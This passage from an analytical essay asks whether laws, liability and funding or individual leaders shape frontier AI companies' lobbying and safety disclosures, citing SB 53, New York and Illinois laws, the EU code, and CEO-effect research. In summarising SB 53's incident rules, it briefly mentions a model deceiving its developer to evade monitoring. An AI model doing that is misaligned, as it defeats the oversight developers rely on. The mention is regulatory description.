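# Do rules, liability and money shape AI companies' policy conduct more than the people who lead them?

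## What is being compared, and what would count as an answer?

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, influence how governments treat those systems. They lobby legislators, send executives to testify, endorse some bills and oppose others, and spend money on political campaigns. They also decide how much to tell the public about what their models can do and how they tested them.

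People usually explain AI companies' policy conduct either by the company's situation (the laws it must obey, the lawsuits it could lose, the investors it has to satisfy) or by the people in charge. Those who favor the first explanation will put their effort into statutes and courts, and will care little when one chief executive replaces another. Appointments and resignations matter more to those who favor the second, who will also expect a reluctant management to get around most rules. No study has yet measured both influences on AI companies side by side, so the evidence has to come from research on other industries and from the AI companies' own short record.

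### Terms

*Policy conduct* covers how a company deals with governments (lobbying, testimony, positions on bills, political spending) and what safety information it publishes. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill before the state legislature passed it in May 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Policy conduct also includes publishing a system card, the report that comes out with a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Whether the company then behaves as its documents promise is a separate question. Organisational researchers call it *decoupling* when a company displays a formal policy to outsiders but does something different in practice.

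A *structural incentive* is a reward, cost or constraint that anyone running the company would face, so it would remain if the chief executive resigned. There are four kinds.

- Regulation. California's SB 53, described below, has obliged the largest AI developers to publish safety documents since January 2026.
- Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts usually enforce after the event. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son, who had confided in ChatGPT.
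- Funding and ownership. Microsoft came out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 with about 27% of the company, and would have held that stake under any chief executive.
- Disclosure norms, meaning expectations, legal or voluntary, that companies publish a certain kind of information. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them.

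Voluntary norms and legal duties overlap. Publishing a safety framework was a voluntary norm in the United States in 2025 and became a legal duty in California a year later, so evidence about frameworks is relevant to both.

*Personnel* means the people who hold the posts that decide policy conduct: chief executives, directors, heads of policy and senior safety staff. The best-known AI example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. Boards are hard to classify under these definitions because the rule on who may appoint OpenAI's directors is structural, while the choice of a particular director is a matter of personnel.

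### The laws

Most of the American evidence on regulation concerns SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

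The act requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects the model's trained parameters from theft, and how it manages the dangers of using a model inside the company before release. The company chooses its own policy on each subject, and the act sets no level of danger at which a release becomes unlawful. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

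Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day they release it. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all the required information is enough.

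A frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's parameters counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its own developer to get round monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office's anonymised summaries start only in January 2027, so the government gets this information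 long before the public sees any of it.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the biggest companies. If SB 53 does change what companies publish, fear of the fine is unlikely to be the main reason.

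Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this light touch in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. AI changes so fast, they argue, that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check the claims. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute reaches a similar verdict in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares California's law with the two that followed it in New York and Illinois. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

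The New York and Illinois laws copy California's thresholds and most of its duties. They differ mainly in timing, speed of reporting and enforcement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 (amended 2026) | 6 July 2026 |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
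| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Main addition | None (first of the three) | An office that can write further rules | Annual independent audit |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can add its own reporting and publication requirements. The bill also requires each large private developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which should eventually make investors' influence easier to study.

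Illinois was the third state to act and the first to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the findings. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The report must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance, so the regulation applies directly to personnel.

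The European Union has a comparable design, but it combines a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary code. Providers of general-purpose models may sign the Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act, and a company that declines has to show it some other way. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signatories write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. These documents are mainly for the AI Office, and the public gets only summaries, where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risk. The possible fines are much larger than the American ones, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or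 €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. The European Commission has had the power to impose these fines on providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that laws of this sort show an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Two gaps in that consensus matter for the comparison with personnel. None of these laws controls what a company tells legislators about a bill, so they bear directly on only half of policy conduct. They also do little about liability. The New York and Illinois texts both rule out any new right for private parties to sue over violations, which fits the shift in state bills from liability towards transparency that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described after the fight over SB 1047.

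### Why the comparison is hard

The thresholds that make these laws manageable also make their effects hard to study. Perhaps ten companies in the world meet both the computing and the revenue thresholds, and SB 53 took effect for all of them on the same day. Economists usually study a law's effects by looking for a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some companies but not others. Staggered state laws often provide one, but they are much less useful here because the same few companies fall under all three state laws, and anyone in Illinois can read a framework that a company posted to comply with California's law. Smaller AI firms escape the heavier duties, but they also have less money, smaller policy teams and weaker models, so a difference in conduct between them and the large developers could have many causes.

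Changes of leadership are also imperfect evidence, because boards do not replace executives at random. A board that thinks the company has been too hostile to regulators might hire a conciliatory chief executive, and the company might then drop its opposition to a bill. This would look like the new leader's doing, even though the board had chosen the strategy before hiring anyone. Resignations can mislead in the same way. A safety executive who leaves in protest usually does so because the company has already changed course, so what the company does next would probably have happened even if the executive had stayed.

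Laws tend to pass after public opinion has shifted. Fortune (2026) reported that the Illinois bill drew nearly unanimous, bipartisan support. Hayden, in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, argues that state AI laws in general reflect a growing public consensus. A company that publishes more after such a law passes may be responding to the law or to the public opinion that produced it.

In California, too, the industry acted before the law required it to. SB 53 includes a legislative finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as a best practice, and New York's legislators repeated it almost word for word. Brookings, the Washington think tank, also judged that much of the law codifies what large companies already claim to do. So a researcher who asks only whether each major company had a framework before and after January 2026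 will mostly find "yes" both times, even if the law changed what companies do. According to the same finding, not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, so any effect should show up in whether the lagging developers improve, how much detail companies give, and whether they explain their changes on time.

The Illinois audit requirement may be a better test. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction has one. If companies that had never published an independent audit of their compliance start doing so in 2028, the statute will be a much better explanation than habit. The test will still be imperfect, because two laws California passed in 2026 may make audits more common whatever Illinois does. Those laws set up standards and a state registry for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states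 laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Finally, the effects of rules and people are hard to separate. SB 53 requires a company to have a framework, but the company's staff decide what goes into it, so how thorough it is can depend on who runs the company. People also move between policy work and the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state working group whose report first outlined SB 53's approach, has since gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI.

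### Four cases

There are so few AI companies that much of the evidence consists of single episodes, which the table sorts by what changed. In the table, "rules" means any structural incentive, so a new investor or a large court judgment counts as a change of rules.

| Rules | Leaders | What a change in conduct can show |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | The effect of the rules, if nothing else shifted at the time |
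| Same | Changed | The effect of the leaders, if the change of course had not come first |
| Changed | Changed | Very little, since either could be the cause |
| Same | Same | That something else moves conduct: competition, an accident, public opinion |

The other rows depend on the bottom row. Suppose companies with the same rules and the same leaders raise their disclosure by ten points a year because customers expect more. Then a rise of twelve points in the year after a new law is evidence that the law added about two points.

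Cases where a company's conduct doesn't change are also informative, though less than they seem. If a company behaves the same way under a new chief executive, its incentives may be driving its conduct, or the board may have picked a successor who agreed with the predecessor. Likewise, a company that doesn't change its conduct after a new law takes effect may be defying the law, or it may have been complying already.

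### Why "which matters more" has no single answer

Even perfect data would leave a problem, as an invented example shows. Two companies, A and B, each keep the same chief executive for two years. A disclosure law takes effect between the first and second years. The companies score as follows on a disclosure scale from 0 to 100.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 25 | 65 |
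| Company B | 15 | 55 |

If we generously assume that the whole gap between A and B is due to their leaders, a researcher who has only the scores from after the law will see one company at 65 and the other at 55. Both face the same law, so the researcher will correctly report that leaders explain 100% of the variation in these scores and the law explains 0%.

A second researcher has the scores from both years. The four scores average 40. Statisticians measure variation by squaring each score's distance from the average and adding the results, which gives 225 + 625 + 625 + 225 = 1,700. The two years average 20 and 60, each 20 points from 40, so the law accounts for 4 × 20², or 1,600. The two companies average 45 and 35, each 5 points from 40, so the leaders account for 4 × 5², or 100. The law now explains 94% of the variation and the leaders 6%.

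Both researchers are correctly describing the same world, in which the law is worth 40 points and the difference between the leaders is worth 10. The shares moved because only one sample included a change of law. Much of the research on executives reports such a share, called the "CEO effect", which is the part of the differences between companies that the statistics attribute to who the chief executive is. A study of companies that all operate under one unchanging set of laws cannot attribute any of the differences between them to those laws. Likewise, a study of executives who all think alike would attribute none of the differences to leaders, even if one dissenter in the job would have made a company act very differently.

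Measuring each effect in points is more useful than assigning it a share of the total. This means estimating how far conduct would move if one particular law replaced another under the same leaders, and how far it would move if one particular leader replaced another under the same law. The answer depends on which laws and leaders are compared. A law that caps penalties at $1 million is a very different change from one that fines companies 3% of turnover, and promoting a loyal deputy is a much smaller change than hiring a determined critic.

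## Why might rules outweigh leaders, or leaders outweigh rules?

Management scholars and economists have long disagreed about whether managers' choices or circumstances determine what companies do. Most of them were not thinking about AI companies, but their theories have different implications for how those companies will behave. In a few places, they also say when each influence should be larger.

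### The case for leaders

The standard argument for the influence of leaders comes from Hambrick and Mason's *Upper Echelons* (1984), which proposed that the backgrounds of a company's senior managers partially predict its strategy and performance. They reasoned that a chief executive receives far more information than anyone could absorb, much of it ambiguous, so experience and values determine what the executive notices. Bekos and Chari, in *Upper Echelons Theory*, describe this as a filter with several layers, in which managers look in only some directions, take in only part of what is there, and interpret that part through their existing beliefs.

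An AI safety bill leaves executives' backgrounds a lot of room to shape their judgment, because nobody knows what the bill will cost, which rival will gain from it or how likely the harm is. A chief executive who came from safety research might see the bill as a reasonable way to earn public trust, while a former venture capitalist might see it as slowing the company down. If Hambrick and Mason are right, two developers under the same law should often take different positions on the next one, and a company's position should change when its managers do.

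It is less clear which managers to study. Hambrick and Mason expected the whole senior team to predict strategy better than the chief executive alone. Bekos and Chari recount that later researchers narrowed this to the people who handle the decision in question, because many senior teams hardly work together. For policy conduct, that probably means the chief executive, the top lawyer and the head of policy. Executives' choices should also reflect their character more closely under pressure, because those with no time to analyse a problem fall back on habit.

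The psychological evidence for Hambrick and Mason's theory is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Researchers rarely observe what executives notice, so they use age, education or career history as a stand-in. Hambrick and Mason also relied on a 1958 study of selective perception, and *Managerial Discretion: Exploring the Black Box of Demographic Research* reports that replications found little support for it. Managers' backgrounds may well predict what companies do, but for a different reason than the theory gives.

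Dessein and Santos (2021), in *Managerial Style and Attention*, offer a different reason, and it requires no bias at all. The managers in their mathematical model are rational and want exactly what the owners want. Each manager has two tasks, say marketing and operations, and each task presents a challenge of unpredictable size. The manager splits a limited amount of attention between the tasks to learn how large the challenges are, chooses a strategy for each, and explains the strategies to the staff. For each task the company earns

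θ² − (a − θ)² − β × (average of (a − s)² across the staff),

where θ is the size of the challenge, a is the manager's strategy, s is what a member of staff actually does, and β is the importance of coordination. The company loses money when the strategy doesn't fit the challenge, and again when the staff don't follow the strategy.

If coordination did not matter, a marketing expert would spend extra time on operations, the weaker subject, and managers with different backgrounds would end up behaving much alike. When coordination matters a lot, the manager does better to explain one ambitious strategy clearly, for whichever challenge looks bigger, and handle the other task in the standard way. Suppose the marketing and operations challenges both have a true size of 10. A sensible person discounts poor evidence, so the expert might see marketing as a 9 and operations as a 3. The expert foresees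 this, expects time spent on operations to be wasted, and spends it all on marketing. This widens the gap, so a small initial difference in expertise produces a very different company.

In Dessein and Santos's model, small differences between managers grow only in complex environments, where reducing uncertainty takes more expertise or attention. Their examples include technology companies and start-ups. In simpler environments, managers work on their weaker task and the differences fade. The model does not cover lobbying, but if the two tasks were keeping regulators' trust and releasing products ahead of rivals, AI companies would differ in conduct by much more than their leaders differ in outlook. Even a manager who is equally good at both tasks ends up specialising in one, more or less arbitrarily, so studies that look for leaders' influence in their CVs will miss some of it.

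### The case for structure

DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), started from the opposite observation, that organisations are very similar. They argued that once a group of organisations forms a recognisable field, its members grow more alike even as their managers try to change them. They attributed this to coercive, mimetic and normative pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Every large developer's safety framework, for example, should cover SB 53's ten subjects. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate others when they are uncertain. A developer that doesn't know how to test whether a model could help build a weapon can borrow a rival's published test. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Safety researchers and lawyers who change employers take their working habits with them,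 so people can make companies more alike without any particular leader making a difference.

DiMaggio and Powell argue that uncertainty makes companies imitate one another, while in Dessein and Santos's model it makes them diverge. Both could be right about different kinds of conduct. A company can copy a safety framework that a rival has posted online, but not what the rival's lobbyist told a senator in private. If both are right in this way, companies' safety documents should become more alike, while their lobbying continues to vary with who leads them.

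Similar documents may also hide different behaviour. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt offices, policies and procedures partly because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Meeting this expectation brings legitimacy and resources. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and close checking would expose the mismatch, so managers let daily work diverge from the formal structure, which is the origin of the idea of decoupling. Goals become vague, professionals work unsupervised, and inspection becomes a ritual. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that ignore data on cure rates. They thought staff could sincerely believe in the formal structure and work hard behind it to make things turn out well.

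Organisations in the same industry are therefore likely to have similar written policies but apply them differently. A disclosure law would mostly determine the headings of an AI company's safety framework, while managers and commercial pressures would determine what the company does when a test result could delay a launch. Later evidence is needed to establish whether companies' safety frameworks fit this pattern.

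Decoupling formal policy from actual practice is harder when outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high-school graduates, whose education is much harder to discredit. An AI model falls between the two. Anyone with access can test its answers, but only the developer knows how carefully it assessed the risks of using the model internally. Illinois's independent audits should tell outsiders more about those assessments, unless companies make the audits ceremonial too, as Meyer and Rowan would expect them to attempt.

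### How much room leaders have

Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein tried to reconcile the two camps in 1987 with the concept of *managerial discretion*, meaning how much freedom of action a manager has. On this view, leaders matter to the extent that constraints leave them room to act. In *(How) Does discretion change over time?*, Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst (2013) describe discretion as the overlap between the options a manager is aware of and the options that powerful parties will tolerate. Hambrick and Finkelstein called the latter the "zone of acceptance".

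A chief executive's discretion depends partly on which options they think of, which makes it an awkward measure of constraint. A chief executive might think of four responses to a bill: endorsing it, asking for amendments, staying silent or funding a campaign against it. Investors would revolt at an endorsement and staff at a hostile campaign, which leaves two options. A replacement would have the same two, but might also think of a fifth that everyone could accept, such as proposing a rival bill.

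*Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviews the research on what gives executives more or less freedom to act. Executives should have more freedom when the market is growing, demand is volatile or competitors' products differ, and less when the industry is heavily regulated or concentrated, or has powerful suppliers or customers. Spare cash and talent also give them more options, while a company's size, age and large past investments leave them fewer. The AI market is growing fast and its products keep changing, but the industry is concentrated and a few investors and chip suppliers have a great deal of power over it. The chief executive of an old and very large company such as Google should have less freedom than the founder of a young one.

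The most specific prediction is that leaders will have more influence over lobbying than over disclosure, because the disclosure laws don't regulate lobbying. The difference should grow as those laws tighten.

Some evidence from other industries fits the theory. Bekos and Chari cite a 1990 study in which the make-up of management teams influenced strategic change more in the computer industry than in natural gas. But Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tried to validate the concept of discretion, and that most measured it only by industry, which is little help in comparing companies within one industry, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

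### How large does a penalty have to be?

Economists have a simple way of working out when a rule leaves managers no room. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will comply when

gain from breaking the rule < (probability of a penalty × size of the penalty) + cost of lost reputation.

Suppose a company that breaks SB 53 has a 50% chance of paying the maximum fine of $1 million, which is probably higher than the real odds. The expected fine is then $0.5 million. For a company with revenue of just over $500 million, the smallest the law counts as a large developer, that is 0.1% of a year's revenue, or about nine hours of sales. A company with revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every five minutes. Ten violations at the same odds would cost the smaller company only 1% of its annual revenue on average. If finishing a required risk assessment would delay a valuable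 release by even a few days, a company won't do it because of the fine alone.

Reputation has to do most of the work, and the cost of a lost reputation is a guess. Say a company with revenue of $10 billion could save $5 million by breaking a disclosure rule. An executive who expects a scandal to cost $20 million in lost business will comply with SB 53. One who expects nobody to notice will not. Now put the same company under the EU's maximum fine, which for its size is $300 million. At a 50% chance the expected fine is $150 million, and both executives comply. Large and likely penalties make the identity of the leader nearly irrelevant, while small ones leave the decision to the leader's judgement. (Some executives will obey any law because it is the law, which is another way for leaders to matter when fines are small.)

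A company can also make compliance easier by promising less. Since it can be fined for violating its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise it to do so. A duty to keep promises may therefore make them vaguer, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

### Lawsuits or regulation?

Liability is a different kind of penalty because its size depends on the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation and identified two situations in which liability deters too little.

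Liability deters a company less when the harm it might cause exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets could spend $200 million on a precaution that removes a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The precaution prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth taking. But the company can lose at most its $10 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million, which is less than the precaution costs. AI companies could plausibly be in this position. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic damage at $1 billion, about two years' revenue for the smallest company it classifies as a large developer.

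The other is harm that never leads to a lawsuit because it is spread thinly over many victims, appears years later or is hard to trace to its source. If courts would hold the company in the example liable only one time in four, its expected cost falls to $25 million, and it will now refuse to pay for even a $50 million precaution.

Regulation avoids both problems because an inspector can penalise a missing precaution without waiting for a disaster. But the inspector has to know which precautions are worthwhile, and Shavell thought that companies often know this better than officials do. Liability lets companies use that knowledge, and it costs the courts nothing until somebody is hurt. He concluded that societies should generally use regulation and liability together. For frontier AI, the very large possible harms strongly favour regulation, while the fact that most of the expertise is inside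 the companies strongly favours liability. SB 53 lets companies choose their own precautions, so officials don't need to know which ones are worthwhile, but this also gives up much of regulation's advantage.

Leaders' beliefs also affect how strongly liability deters a company. If a disaster would cost the company $10 billion, an executive who puts the chance of it at 1 in 100 will calculate an expected cost of $100 million, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 will calculate $1 million. In most industries, repeated accidents would settle such a disagreement, but AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from.

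### Why companies may keep warnings to themselves

In theory, voluntary disclosure could make much of this unnecessary. If customers assume that a silent company has something to hide, the safest company will publish its test results. The next safest will then look bad if it stays silent, so it will publish too, and so on until only the least safe company says nothing. This reasoning fails if publishing is expensive, or if outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to report.

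Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, adds the problem that a company's safety warnings also inform its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders patch the flaws, but the announcement also let rivals know that it had built such a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity users, though Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement affected the timing.

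Ding's model has one laboratory and one rival. The laboratory tests its system and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, which it can publish at some cost or withhold. It can't invent a warning. Only the laboratory knows whether it has reached an important technical milestone. A published warning lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt both companies. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival may take a warning as a sign of progress and speed up its own research. That raises the accident risk again, and it hurts the laboratory most when the laboratory is ahead.

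Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often than others with the same evidence. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as a weaker sign that the laboratory is advanced. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, and the rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that it faces an advanced one. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that their share of the remaining warnings would fall below 60%, and the rival would no longer want to speed up. It therefore speeds up just often enough to keep that share at 60%.

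The table gives the results for Ding's example if a government or the public rewards warnings with money, good publicity or legal protection. Rewards are in the model's own units, and accident risk is compared with a world in which nobody can issue warnings.

| Reward for warning | Dangerous findings published | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
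| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

Rewarding laboratories for warnings leads to more warnings but also more racing. A modest reward is best here, and a large one leaves everyone less safe than if warnings were impossible. An official who checked the published warnings would see no sign of trouble, because the warnings remain accurate and the share that comes from advanced laboratories hardly changes. With no reward, another possible outcome is that every laboratory stays silent for fear that its rival would treat any warning as proof of a lead. Ding shows that this outcome fails one standard test of plausibility.

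At a reward of 3.25, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the rival's response to a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, even though the confidential reports protect somewhat less well. California's confidential incident reports are somewhat similar, but they go to a state office and concern incidents that have already happened.

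In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when there is no outside reward, because a laboratory that gains only a lower chance of an accident won't publish if it expects the racing to cancel that benefit. This gives leaders a role that Ding does not discuss. A chief executive who cares more about accidents would issue more warnings, and these would still lower the risk, whereas the same number of warnings prompted by rewards might raise it. The percentages are illustrations, not estimates. Real announcements also tend to include performance figures, which the model leaves out, so rivals probably learn more from them than from the warnings in the model.

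### What the market pays for

Companies also decide how much to spend on making their models safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies add their own safety training and then compete for customers. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. More training data makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

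The agencies have good reason to invest, because a safer chatbot lowers their costs and wins business from competitors. Tsoy finds that they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its training benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose it recovers half, the agencies pay by subscription and still do some training themselves, and the number of useful examples grows with the square root of the provider's data. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay for more as a group, but they bargain separately.

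In this model, a minimum safety standard never lowers total investment, and raises it if the standard is strict enough to bind. If the standard is too strict, the provider may leave the market or the agencies may give up on AI. Higher fines for accidents also increase investment, but reduce profits. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety investment doesn't change, because the provider raises its fees to match. Adding to the existing liability increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it mainly reduces the profits that pay for safety work.

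Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and fines as large as they need to be, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million. The model also excludes catastrophic risks, the main subject of the state laws. Like Ding's model, it doesn't represent individual leaders, so two providers with the same costs and customers will always behave identically. Such models can show the direction of incentives, but they leave out the differences between leaders that Hambrick and Mason thought decisive.

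Models such as Tsoy's give a baseline for judging companies' positions on bills. The provider in Tsoy's model has already chosen the level of safety that earns it the most, so any standard that forces it to do more must reduce its profit. A provider that cared only about that profit would oppose the standard, while customers who stood to gain would support it. An AI company that endorses a costly rule must therefore have a reason outside the model, such as an advantage over rivals, the hope of avoiding a stricter law, or the convictions of the people who run it.

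## How much do executives change what companies do?

If a company has only ever had one chief executive, economists cannot use statistics to separate the leader's habits from the company's. They therefore look for managers who have changed jobs. If different companies buy more rivals than usual while the same manager works for them, the manager may be the reason.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 senior managers across about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two companies. Bertrand and Schoar first predicted each company's decisions from its long-run average, the calendar year and current conditions such as its size. They then added a term for each manager and checked how much more of the variation this explained.

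Accounting for individual managers explained just over four percentage points more of the variation in company policy, on average. The gain was about 2 points for debt, 5 for research spending, 7 for dividends and 11 for the number of acquisitions. The differences between managers were large even though these shares are small. The average company made 0.7 acquisitions a year. When managers are ranked by their effect on acquisitions, one a quarter of the way up lowered that figure by 0.49, and one three-quarters of the way up raised it by 0.44. The shares are small partly because the sample includes many years in which a company had managers who never moved between companies. Including those years lowers the share without making any manager's effect smaller.

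Managers also seemed to take their habits from one company to the next. If a manager's first company had one percentage point more debt than predicted, the second tended to have about half a point more. When Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years early, the pattern almost vanished, so the changes came after the manager arrived. But they did not claim that the managers caused the changes, because boards don't appoint managers at random.

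### Did the leader cause the change?

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examined what happened when a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the company's situation. If leaders impose their own tastes, company policy should change more than usual after such a departure, in one direction or another. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce found no unusually large changes. An early version of the study, which Small (2011) summarized in *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and counted departures due to death, ill health and, for some purposes, ordinary retirement.

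They did find unusually large changes after other departures, such as dismissals. This suggests that boards often decide on a new course and then choose a leader to carry it out. Boards may still need the right leader, since the changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. That would be odd if any competent manager could have done the job.

Jenter, Matveyev and Roth came to a different conclusion in *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) by concentrating on sudden deaths. They found 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After allowing for the wider market, share prices barely moved on average in the four days around the announcement of a sudden death. But the price fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth.

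Shareholders were good at predicting how losing a leader would affect a company. In the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions, profitability tended to fall, and over three years these companies failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies that had not lost a leader. The third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Average profitability hardly changed, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

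Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in profitability when the chief executive died after an illness. Fee and colleagues had combined these deaths with sudden ones, which may be why they missed the effect. A sudden death is the better test of whether a leader matters, because the board has had no time to prepare. It is still an imperfect test of policy conduct, because a chief executive could be worth a great deal to shareholders without changing what the company says to legislators.

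Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) raised a more basic challenge in *Revisiting managerial “style”*. They repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got generally weaker results. Then they randomly assigned each manager's periods of employment to companies where the manager had never worked. The managers could not have influenced these companies, yet the fictional careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Much of the apparent effect of managers could therefore come from the statistical method.

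Their test can also miss real effects. In a discussion paper on these methods, Carow (2024) simulated companies whose managers did have an influence, then shuffled the managers in the same way. When few managers changed jobs, the shuffled data explained about as much as the original, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the managers had no effect. Carow recommends first checking, for each dataset, how much the shuffle would weaken an effect of known size. Bertrand and Schoar's four percentage points are therefore not a reliable measure of managers' influence, although nobody has shown that the true figure is zero.

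### How researchers divide the credit

Management scholars usually measure the CEO effect on return on assets, a company's profit divided by the value of what it owns. They calculate how much of the variation the average for each calendar year explains, then how much more they can explain by adding the averages for each industry, company and chief executive, in that order. In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) applied this method to listed American companies. They attributed 2.5% of the variation to the year, 9.3% to the industry, 25.8% to the company and 18.0% to the chief executive, which left 44.4% unexplained.

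The result depends heavily on the order of the steps. When Quigley and Graffin enter chief executives first, using the same data, the CEO effect rises from 18.0% to 52.8%. A chief executive's average result reflects the company and the industry as well as the person, so the analysis attributes what they share to whichever category is entered first. Entering chief executives last is cautious, but it is only a convention.

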